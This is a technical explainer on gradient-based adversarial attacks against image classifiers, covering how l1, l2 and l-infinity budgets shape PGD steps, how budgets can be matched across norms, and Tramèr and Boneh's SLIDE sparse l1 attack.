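# Sparse gradient attacks on neural networks: how the choice of l1, l2 or l-infinity norm changes the attack

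## Gradient attacks and the norms that limit them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The input is typically a photograph that the network labels correctly until the attacker makes small changes to its pixel values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, an image classifier of that period, labelled all of them as ostriches, and they printed the differences magnified tenfold.

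A gradient attack uses calculus to compute how the network's error responds to each number in the input, then changes the input in a direction that raises the error. Any classifier fails if the picture changes enough, so a successful attack is informative only if the change is limited. The limit is usually set on a norm, a rule that turns a long list of changes into one number for their size. Nearly all the experiments concern image classifiers, and the notation below is written for them.

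### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image can be written as a list x of numbers, or coordinates, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). A colour pixel has three coordinates, for red, green and blue. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 coordinates. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of 3,072 numbers, and the network receives x + δ.

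The loss L(x + δ, y) measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Attackers work with the loss because the label itself stays constant and then jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. The attack is then this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

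The budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have. The second condition keeps x + δ within the pixel range, so that it is a valid image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts the attack in this form, with a general set S of allowed perturbations. For the problem above, S contains every δ that meets both conditions.

A high loss does not always mean that the network predicts the wrong label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy below 0.69 means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so the network is right. Above 2.30, the correct label has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more. Between those values the network may be right or wrong, and the attacker has to check the predicted label.

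All of this assumes that the attacker knows the network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) make the white-box assumption, which gives the attacker complete access to the architecture and parameters. They consider this realistic because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and use the result against the original. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, from untargeted ones, which accept any wrong label, as in the problem above.

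### One iteration of projected gradient descent

No formula gives the best δ, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Attackers instead search for a good δ step by step, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation, but here the attacker uses the method to increase the loss. Each iteration starts from the current δ and has three parts.

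1. **Gradient.** Compute g = ∇L(x + δ, y), the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the input. Entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, yields all 3,072 slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the network.
2. **Step.** Move to u = δ + η · s(g). The function s turns the gradient into a direction, and the step size η sets how far to go.
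3. **Return to the allowed set.** Replace δ by P(u), the point of S closest to u in ordinary straight-line distance. If u already lies in S, it stays where it is.

Suppose a coordinate of the original image is 0.95 and the gradient step would increase it by 0.10. The result, 1.05, exceeds the maximum pixel value of 1, so the projection has to cut the change to +0.05 or less. It may also have to shrink the changes to other coordinates to keep the whole perturbation within budget.

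The attacker repeats the loop for a set number of iterations, often from a random starting point and sometimes from several. The choice of norm affects the shape of S, the function s and the projection P, but not the gradient g at a given point of a given network.

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the local maxima were far apart. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used l-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The later history of l1 attacks gives reason to check the conjecture before extending it to other norms.

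### The norms and the l0 count

Take a toy input with four coordinates and the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

| Measure | Definition | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| l2 norm | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l-infinity norm | largest absolute change | 0.4 |
| l0 count | number of coordinates changed, by any amount | 2 |

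Spreading the same total change evenly, as (0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175), keeps the l1 norm at 0.7 but lowers the l2 norm to 0.35 and the l-infinity norm to 0.175, while the l0 count doubles to 4. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) points out that an l1 budget limits how much an attacker may change an image but not how that change is distributed.

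The set of all perturbations within budget is called a ball, whatever its shape. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc of radius ε. The l-infinity ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes, and at its corners both coordinates have changed by the full ε. The l1 ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees, so its corners lie on the axes, where only one coordinate has changed, by the full ε.

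A limit of one on the l0 count allows only points on the two axes, which form a cross bounded by the pixel range. This set is not convex, because the midpoint of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.25), which changes both coordinates and so falls outside the set. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives this non-convexity as the reason ordinary PGD usually fails to find strong perturbations under such a limit. The l0 count is also not a true norm, since it stays the same when every change is doubled.

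The l0 value also depends on whether one counts pixels or coordinates. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, as do Zhong and Liu, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. If 0.3 and −0.4 in the example were the red and green values of one pixel, the perturbation would change two coordinates but only one pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and three times as many coordinates, so an "l0 of 20" that doesn't specify the unit is ambiguous by up to a factor of three.

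The valid pixel range then cuts off part of each ball. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) draw the l1 ball around a point in three dimensions with and without this cut, and the two solids look very different. They expect the effect to be largest for l1, because l1 budgets are numerically much larger than l2 or l-infinity budgets.

### Fixed budgets, smallest perturbations and the score

The problem above describes a fixed-budget attack, in which the attacker is given ε and seeks the highest loss within it. In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker instead seeks the smallest ‖δ‖ that makes the network misclassify the input, while keeping pixel values in the valid range. The result is the size of that perturbation.

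Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, show how a minimum-norm attack can also estimate a model's accuracy under a fixed perturbation budget. Suppose the attack finds perturbations of l2 norm 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for four images. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make the model misclassify the first two images, and an attacker with a budget of 1 the first three. One run therefore yields a curve of accuracy against budget. The curve is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, since a better search might have found a smaller perturbation for any of the four images.

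*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, for a stated norm and budget. In the example, it is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1. A lower figure means a stronger attack. A high figure may mean that the network is robust, but *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) warns that it may also mean a weak implementation of the attack.

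*Adversarial training* is the main defence. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network and trains it on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Training therefore adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the same loss that the attack maximises. Because the attack runs at every step, its speed matters as much as its strength.

*Gradient masking* occurs when the gradient near an input does not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. PGD then fails and the network looks robust, although a search that doesn't use gradients may still find these examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists masking among the most common reasons that a defence seems to work but is later broken.

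### From one l2 attack to many norms

The first attack was a minimum-norm attack under l2. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in the valid range. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. Each image needed its own optimisation, which was too slow for routine use in training.

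*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the optimisation with one step. Its fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around x and takes the best l-infinity step for that linear function. The method was based on an explanation of why tiny changes work. A network repeatedly forms weighted sums of many inputs. If the n weights in a sum have average size m, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the sum by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the sum moves by about 3, though no single input changes noticeably.

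On MNIST, a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.25 fooled one network on 89.4% of images. A network of the same kind, adversarially trained with that attack, misclassified 17.9% of the attacked images. The test used the same attack as the training, and a single step is a weak search for adversarial examples, so a stronger attack might fool the network more often.

Carlini and Wagner soon built stronger, separate attacks for the l0 count, l2 and l-infinity. All three succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Mądry and colleagues then made multi-step PGD the standard tool for both attack and training, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) records 27–64% for adversarially trained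 CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, with accuracy on unaltered images between 82% and 94%.

Masked gradients made many results unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. It broke six of these completely and one partly. One warning sign it lists is that an attack without gradients beats an attack that uses them. Gradients give an attacker extra information, which should never make the attack weaker, so such a result means that the gradient search has got stuck.

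Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) noted in *EAD* that nobody had yet explored l1 examples rigorously, although l1 is a common convex stand-in for the l0 count. Their attack penalises a mixture of l1 and squared l2 size, and at every iteration it restores the original value of any coordinate that has moved less than a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found plain PGD inefficient under l1 and designed SLIDE, which changes a chosen fraction of the coordinates at each step. They also trained an MNIST network on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. The network seemed to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%, which showed that training on strong gradient attacks can itself produce gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2021) showed that earlier work had overstated l1 robustness because the existing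 l1 versions of PGD handled the pixel range only approximately.

Attacks that limit the number of changed pixels grew out of older greedy methods that alter the most influential pixels first, but strong gradient versions came after the l1 work. Zhong and Liu split the perturbation into a mask, which selects the pixels, and a list of values for them, and update both by gradient. However, a full pixel change is too large for the gradient to predict its effect well. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 between the predicted and true effects of adding one changed pixel, across nine CIFAR-10 networks. On networks trained against Zhong and Liu's attack, that attack fails on 75–84% of images, while a random search fails on 35–61%, the same warning sign noted in 2018. The 2026 attack instead uses the gradient to choose candidate pixels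 and keeps a change only if it moves the loss in the attacker's favor. In 17 of 18 settings, it beats the standard ensemble of three attacks or comes within one percentage point of it.

These attacks differ in search method, number of iterations and target network as well as in norm, so comparing two published attacks reveals little about the norms themselves. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It sets each norm's budget so that the network's accuracy falls to a third of its normal value, then compares the perturbations. Many accounts of the norm's effect are unclear because "sparse" can refer to a step that alters few coordinates, a finished perturbation that alters few coordinates, or a perturbation that people cannot see. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others.

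## Perturbation size: why budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly

Attacks on CIFAR-10 usually use an l-infinity budget of 8/255, an l2 budget of 0.5 or an l1 budget of 12, the values Croce and Hein give in *Mind the Box*. The l1 figure is about 380 times the l-infinity figure, but this doesn't make the l1 attacker stronger, because the l1 budget limits the total absolute change across all 3,072 coordinates, while the l-infinity budget limits the change to each coordinate separately. How the budgets compare depends on how the attacker spreads the change and how the network responds to it.

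### How far apart the norms can be

For any perturbation δ with d coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

If δ changes only one coordinate, all three norms equal the size of that change, and the first chain holds with equality. If δ changes every coordinate by the same absolute amount a, the l1 norm is d·a, the l2 norm is √d·a and the l-infinity norm is a, and the second chain holds with equality. Changing m coordinates by a each falls in between, with norms m·a, √m·a and a. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so two perturbations with the same l2 norm can differ by a factor of about 55 in l1 norm.

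Image files store each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255, or one grey level. The table gives the norms of five perturbations and the usual budgets that each one falls within.

| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | l1 norm | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | Within budget for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 grey levels in every coordinate | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | l-infinity |
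| 2.3 grey levels in every coordinate | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 | l2, l-infinity |
| Just under 1 grey level in every coordinate | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 | all three |
| Full change, from 0 to 1 or back, in 12 coordinates | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | l1 |
| Change of 0.5 in one coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | l1, l2 |

None of the three balls contains another. An l-infinity attacker who changes every coordinate by the full budget produces a perturbation 3.5 times the l2 budget and 8 times the l1 budget. An l1 attacker who spreads the budget evenly changes each coordinate by less than one grey level, but can instead move 12 coordinates across the full range if they start at one end of it. A coordinate at 0.5 can move by only 0.5, so in a mid-grey image the same budget allows the largest possible change in 24 coordinates.

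The usual budgets also vary between papers. Tramèr and Boneh trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Their l-infinity budget is half of Croce and Hein's, but their l1 budget is about two-thirds of Croce and Hein's.

### The distance to a linear boundary

The norms of δ describe the attacker's spending. To see what the spending buys, take a classifier with two classes that computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The gradient of the score is w, the same at every point. The margin |f(x)| is the amount by which the score has to change before the class flips. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs the largest w·δ that the budget allows. For a budget of 1, that maximum is called the dual norm of w:

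‖w‖* = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

Each norm has its own dual.

- With an l-infinity budget of 1, the attacker moves every coordinate by 1 in the useful direction and gains |w₁| + … + |w_d|, the l1 norm of w.
- With an l2 budget of 1, the attacker moves along w itself and gains the l2 norm of w.
- With an l1 budget of 1, the attacker spends everything on the coordinate with the steepest slope and gains the l-infinity norm of w.

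Since the score is linear, a budget of r moves it r times as far. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size

r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this for every lp norm with p ≥ 1. The dual of lp is lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In the table below, the margin and the l2 norm of the gradient are both fixed at 1, the pixel range is ignored, and only the gradient's shape varies. The last row uses Franceschi and colleagues' limits for a gradient in a random direction.

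| Shape of the gradient (d = 3,072) | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly | 55.4 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Random direction | about 14 | 1 | 0.023 |

The l2 distance to the decision boundary is the same in every row. Spreading the gradient makes the l-infinity distance 55 times smaller and the l1 distance 55 times larger. So the shape of the gradient determines which norm lets a small perturbation succeed, and you can't tell which from the budgets alone.

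Tramèr and Boneh analyse a task in which a classifier's gradient can be concentrated in one feature or spread over many. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and each of d weak features equals α/√d times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has its whole gradient in one coordinate. It withstands every l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an l1 perturbation just over 1 flips its answer. A classifier that adds up the weak features has a gradient spread evenly across them. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, it is right about 98% of the time. To flip its answer on a typical input, an l1 attacker has to change the features by a total of about 111, while an l-infinity attacker has to shift each feature by only 0.036. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier for this task has an average error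 rate of at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer, across two attacks, one with an l-infinity budget of 2α/√d and the other with an l1 budget of 2.

### Whether deep networks follow the formula

A deep network has no single w, because its gradient changes from point to point. Croce and Hein (2019) therefore reapply the formula at every iteration in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They use the difference between two class scores as the margin and divide it by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. Each norm gives a different denominator, so the class with the closest estimated boundary can change with the norm.

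The formula assumes that the boundary is flat near the image. Random noise can test this, because most of it runs parallel to a flat boundary and brings the image no closer to it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives that, under l2, noise must then be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. Franceschi and colleagues extended the prediction to other norms and tested it on VGG-19, a deep network trained on ImageNet photographs. From the smallest adversarial perturbation of each of 200 images, they predicted how much noise would change the label in 1.5% of draws. The predictions were accurate across the norms they tried, even though they had fitted the one free constant on a linear digit classifier. This is good evidence that the boundary is flat in random directions, but weaker evidence about the path from the image to the boundary, along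 which the score could still curve.

Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks combine a fraction of the l1 budget with the complementary fraction of the l-infinity budget on the same image. If the score is linear, the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't beat the better of them. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against both norms, accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker chose the better single-norm attack for each image and 58.0% with mixtures. The network was close to linear at those budgets, but not exactly linear.

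Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences at many strengths. Vulnerability plotted against the average size of the loss gradient gave almost the same curve for every defence. Their l-infinity budget was 0.005, about a sixth of the usual one, and a linear approximation is most accurate for such small changes.

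The formula fails when the slope at the image does not predict the effect of a larger change. Tramèr and Boneh found this in an MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks. Its first layer had learned thresholds, so a black pixel had no effect until it brightened by more than the training budget. The slope for that pixel is zero, so the formula puts the boundary far away, but an l1 or l2 attacker can brighten the pixel past the threshold. The weak correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing a whole pixel on CIFAR-10 is a milder case of the same problem.

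The limited pixel range affects l1 attacks most, because the best l1 perturbation of a linear score changes only one coordinate. In the random-gradient example, that coordinate would have to change by 14, but the pixel range allows at most 1. The attacker must also change coordinates with smaller slopes, which raises the l1 distance actually needed.

### Ways of matching budgets

Most researchers reuse the budgets from earlier papers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends this so that new attacks and defences can be compared with old ones, and adds that the exact value matters little once a perturbation is mostly invisible. This is sound advice for comparing two l2 attacks, but it gives no reason to treat 0.5 in l2 as equivalent to 8/255 in l-infinity. For the linear score with a random gradient in the table of distances above, the usual budgets are 0.87 times the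 distance to the boundary in l1, 0.5 times in l2 and 1.39 times in l-infinity, so the l2 budget is the most restrictive relative to that distance.

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, choose budgets that give the two balls the same volume. This requires

ε₂ = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · ε∞,

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For large d, the right-hand side is about 0.48 · √d · ε∞, so on CIFAR-10 an l-infinity budget of 0.03 goes with an l2 budget of 0.8.

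*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses a cruder conversion, ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, to turn an l-infinity budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 into an l2 budget of 36/255. That result matches d = 1,024, the number of pixels. If d counts all 3,072 coordinates, the formula gives about 62/255.

Volume is a strange measure in so many dimensions, since enlarging a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by more than 10¹³ when d is 3,072. Araujo and colleagues also prove that when l2 and l-infinity balls have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share approaches zero as d grows. The leading term of their bound is about 10⁻¹³ for CIFAR-10, although their table gives 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which does not follow from the formula. They conclude that a defence against attacks in one norm does not guarantee any protection against attacks in the other.

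Training against l-infinity attacks can still give some protection against l2 attacks, even without a guarantee. Attackers do not draw perturbations at random from the ball, and the network that Araujo and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks kept 37% accuracy under the equal-volume l2 attack, while an undefended network kept none. The l2 attack did have to change shape against the trained network. At the same l2 norm of 0.83, its largest single change averaged 0.200 there, compared with 0.075 on the undefended network.

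Simon-Gabriel and colleagues match budgets by the change they allow per coordinate, setting ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p) so that a change of ε∞ in every coordinate exactly uses up each budget. On this scale, their results for networks trained against l2 and l-infinity attacks were almost the same. They did not test l1, where the rule lets an attacker concentrate large changes in a few coordinates. An l1 budget that allows a change of 8 grey levels in every coordinate also allows a full change in 96 coordinates.

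The rules disagree widely. Starting from an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and ignoring the pixel range, they give these budgets for CIFAR-10:

| Rule | l2 budget | l1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | 0.5 | 12 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | 35.5 |
| Equal effect on a linear score with a random gradient | 1.39 | about 20 |
| Same even change in every coordinate | 1.74 | 96.4 |

The third rule equalises the damage in theory, while Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) equalise it by experiment in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓ_p Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. For each network and dataset, they measure accuracy on unaltered images and set a third of it as the target. They then look for the budget in each norm at which the attack lowers accuracy to that target. For a network that is right on 90% of unaltered images, the target is 30%. They did this for nine architectures and four image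 collections, with p running from 1 to 2, so they did not test l-infinity. Since every attack does the same damage, they can compare the sparsity and smoothness of the perturbations without giving one norm an easier task.

But if the success rate is fixed in advance, it cannot show which norm is more effective. The difference would appear in the budgets instead, and Duhme and colleagues do not list them. The budgets also depend on the quality of the search, because a weak attack needs a larger budget to reach the same success rate. Duhme and colleagues use one algorithm at p = 1 and another above it. Their measurements shift abruptly between p = 1 and p = 1.01, which they attribute to the change of algorithm.

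The match also holds at only one level of accuracy. Two attacks may each leave 30% of images correctly classified at their matched budgets, but when both budgets are halved, one may leave 50% and the other 70%. Even at the matched budgets, the attacks may fail on different images.

### Larger images

A budget that suits small images may not suit large ones, even within one norm. Developers usually start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for common feedforward networks in this initial state, each entry of the gradient shrinks like 1/√d as the number of input values d grows. The gradient's l2 norm then stays constant and its l1 norm grows like √d. The boundary formula implies that, for a fixed margin, the l2 perturbation an attacker needs stays the same size, the l-infinity perturbation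 shrinks like 1/√d, and the l1 perturbation grows like √d.

This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction of linear growth. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, the sum would change by 0.55 instead of 3 if the weights had the typical initial size of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018.

To test whether training would undo the pattern, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. The l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, while their accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so the added vulnerability came from the networks. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

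Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes. Across diverse architectures, including robust ones, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. They measure distortion by the mean squared error, ‖δ‖₂²/d. If the smallest successful perturbation kept the same l2 norm, doubling the width and height of the image would quadruple d and cut the mean squared error to a quarter. The fall in mean squared error therefore doesn't by itself show that attackers can manage with a smaller l2 budget at higher resolution.

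Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also re-examine the explanation that adversarial examples arise from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Shafahi and colleagues had considered a class whose images are spread over the unit cube with density at most U, and a classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to that class. They proved that a fraction of at least 1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the images are either misclassified or within l2 distance ε of a point with a different label. With U = 1, a distance of 1 would be enough for this to hold for 99% of the images, however large the dimension d is.

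Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this part shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. U then grows exponentially, and the bound can fall below zero, where it rules nothing out. They leave open whether larger images are easier to attack because of the geometry of image data or the way the networks are built.

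## The direction of a gradient step, and why l1 steps need their sparsity set

The dual norm gives the largest change in a linear score that a budget allows. PGD does the same calculation at every iteration, with the gradient g of the loss in place of the weights w. A small step v changes the loss by about v·g. The steepest step for a norm is the v of norm at most 1 that maximizes this product, and the PGD loop uses it as s(g). The steepest l1 step changes only one coordinate per iteration, which Tramèr and Boneh found highly inefficient. An l1 attacker therefore has to choose how many coordinates each step changes, a setting that l-infinity and l2 attacks don't have.

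### The steepest step for each norm

The steepest step is the attacker's best move against a linear score, with g in place of w. It is the signs of g under l-infinity, g/‖g‖₂ under l2, and a change in the steepest coordinate alone under l1. Under l-infinity, each coordinate can move by the full amount regardless of the others. Under l2, v·g equals ‖v‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the gradient, so it is largest when the two point the same way. Under l1, the absolute entries of v add up to at most 1, so v·g is at most a weighted average of the absolute slopes, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

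In each case a step of length ε has a predicted gain of ε times the dual norm of g. (In a multi-step attack, the step size η takes the place of ε.) For the gradient g = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05, −0.02), the steps are:

| Norm | Steepest step of length ε | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | ε · (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.97ε |
| l2 | ε · (0.84, −0.51, 0.17, 0.08, −0.03) | 0.59ε |
| l1 | ε · (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50ε |

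The gains can't be used to rank the norms, because ε limits a different norm of the step in each row. For instance, the l-infinity step has an l1 length of 5ε.

The l1, l2 and l-infinity steps belong to one family. For an lp norm with p between 1 and infinity, the steepest step changes coordinate i in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the changes become equal in size. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the step concentrates on the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude. In the example, the second coordinate moves 60% as far as the first at p = 2, 36% as far at p = 1.5 and only 0.6% as far at p = 1.1.

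The l1 step can also change abruptly. If the first slope fell from 0.5 to 0.29, the whole l1 step would jump to the second coordinate. The l-infinity step would stay the same, and the l2 step would only tilt.

### Why a worse step on paper can win

An attacker can also divide an l1 step among several coordinates. In the example, an equal split over the two steepest coordinates gives the step ε · (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0). Its predicted gain is 0.5 · 0.5ε + 0.5 · 0.3ε = 0.4ε, compared with 0.5ε for the steepest coordinate alone. The predicted gain from an equal split over the m steepest coordinates is ε times the average of their absolute slopes, so adding the next steepest coordinate can never increase it.

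But the prediction assumes that the slopes stay constant. Suppose instead that each slope shrinks by 1 for every unit its coordinate moves, and that the coordinates do not affect one another. Moving the first coordinate by t then raises the loss by 0.5t − t²/2, and moving the second by t in its useful direction raises it by 0.3t − t²/2. With an l1 budget of 0.6, some of the attacker's options are:

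| Use of the budget | Gradients computed | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.6 on one coordinate | 1 | 0.12 |
| One step of 0.6 split over two coordinates | 1 | 0.15 |
| Two one-coordinate steps of 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Three one-coordinate steps of 0.2 | 3 | 0.16 |

The linear predictions for the first two rows are 0.30 and 0.24, so the curvature reverses their order. The one-coordinate attack eventually reaches the highest loss that this budget allows, 0.16, but it needs three gradients to do better than the split step did with one. At a budget of 0.1 the curvature hardly matters, and the one-coordinate step reaches a loss of 0.045, compared with 0.0375 for the split step. Short one-coordinate steps are therefore a sound way to raise the loss, but an attacker needs many of them, each with a new gradient.

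A one-coordinate step ignores more of the gradient on a real image. Backpropagation computes 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the step uses one of them. If the attacker starts from the unaltered image and runs ten iterations, at most ten coordinates change. Each can move by at most 1, so the total l1 change is at most 10, below the usual budget of 12. Croce and Hein also judge that the one-coordinate direction works badly with few iterations.

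Spreading the step loses fairly little by comparison. If the 3,072 slopes were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, splitting the step equally over the steepest 31 coordinates would keep about three-quarters of the gain from moving only the steepest one, and splitting it over all of them would keep about a fifth. The gradient of a trained network does not follow a bell curve exactly, but the attacker still loses little by moving many coordinates together as long as their slopes are close to the steepest.

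Attacks that limit the number of changed pixels have a similar problem. In the mask-based attack of *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, only the selected pixels have a gradient, which can make the search as slow as coordinate descent, which adjusts one variable at a time. The attack therefore uses a second gradient, computed as if the mask had not been forced to be sparse.

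### The Sparse l1 Descent attack

Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE, replaces the single coordinate with a chosen fraction of the coordinates. Its settings are the budget ε, the step size η, the number of iterations and a percentile q. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
2. Ignore any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and whose slope points out of the pixel range.
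3. Find the q-th percentile of the absolute slopes.
4. Build a list e with the sign of gᵢ wherever |gᵢ| reaches that percentile, and 0 everywhere else.
5. Divide e by its l1 norm, which is simply the number of selected coordinates, and add η times the result to δ.
6. Replace δ by the nearest point of the l1 ball of radius ε.

In the five-coordinate example with q at 60%, the first five operations give the split step above, η · (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0). Taking signs discards the difference between the slopes 0.5 and 0.3, so both coordinates move equally far. The division keeps the l1 length of the step at η however many coordinates the percentile selects. Without it, a denser step would also be longer, so changing q would change both the sparsity and the length of the step.

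Tramèr and Boneh give the rule about coordinates at the edge of the pixel range only in their text, not in their printed algorithm, so it is easy to overlook when reimplementing the attack. The rule matters most for one-coordinate steps. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes how these steps can fail. If the steepest coordinate is already at its limit, the step pushes it outside the valid range, and the return to that range undoes the step. The next iteration then computes the same gradient and repeats the failed step. One blocked coordinate wastes about 3% of a step that selects 31 coordinates, but all of a step that selects only one.

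Shirian and colleagues ran SLIDE with its released settings, which they report as the 99th percentile and a step size of 0.255ε. On CIFAR-10 the 99th percentile leaves 1% of 3,072 coordinates, or about 31. With Tramèr and Boneh's own budget of ε = 2000/255, the step size is 2, so each selected coordinate moves by about 0.065, or 16 grey levels. A single coordinate could not take the whole step, because the pixel range limits its change to 1. Unless some steps cancel out, the budget is used up after about four, and the attacker can then only move change from some coordinates to others.

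A percentile sets the fraction of coordinates selected, so their number grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and the same setting selects about 1,505 of them. Shirian and colleagues use a budget of 20 there, which makes the step 5.1 long and moves each selected coordinate by less than one grey level. With the same two settings and their CIFAR-10 budget of 4, each selected coordinate moves by about eight grey levels.

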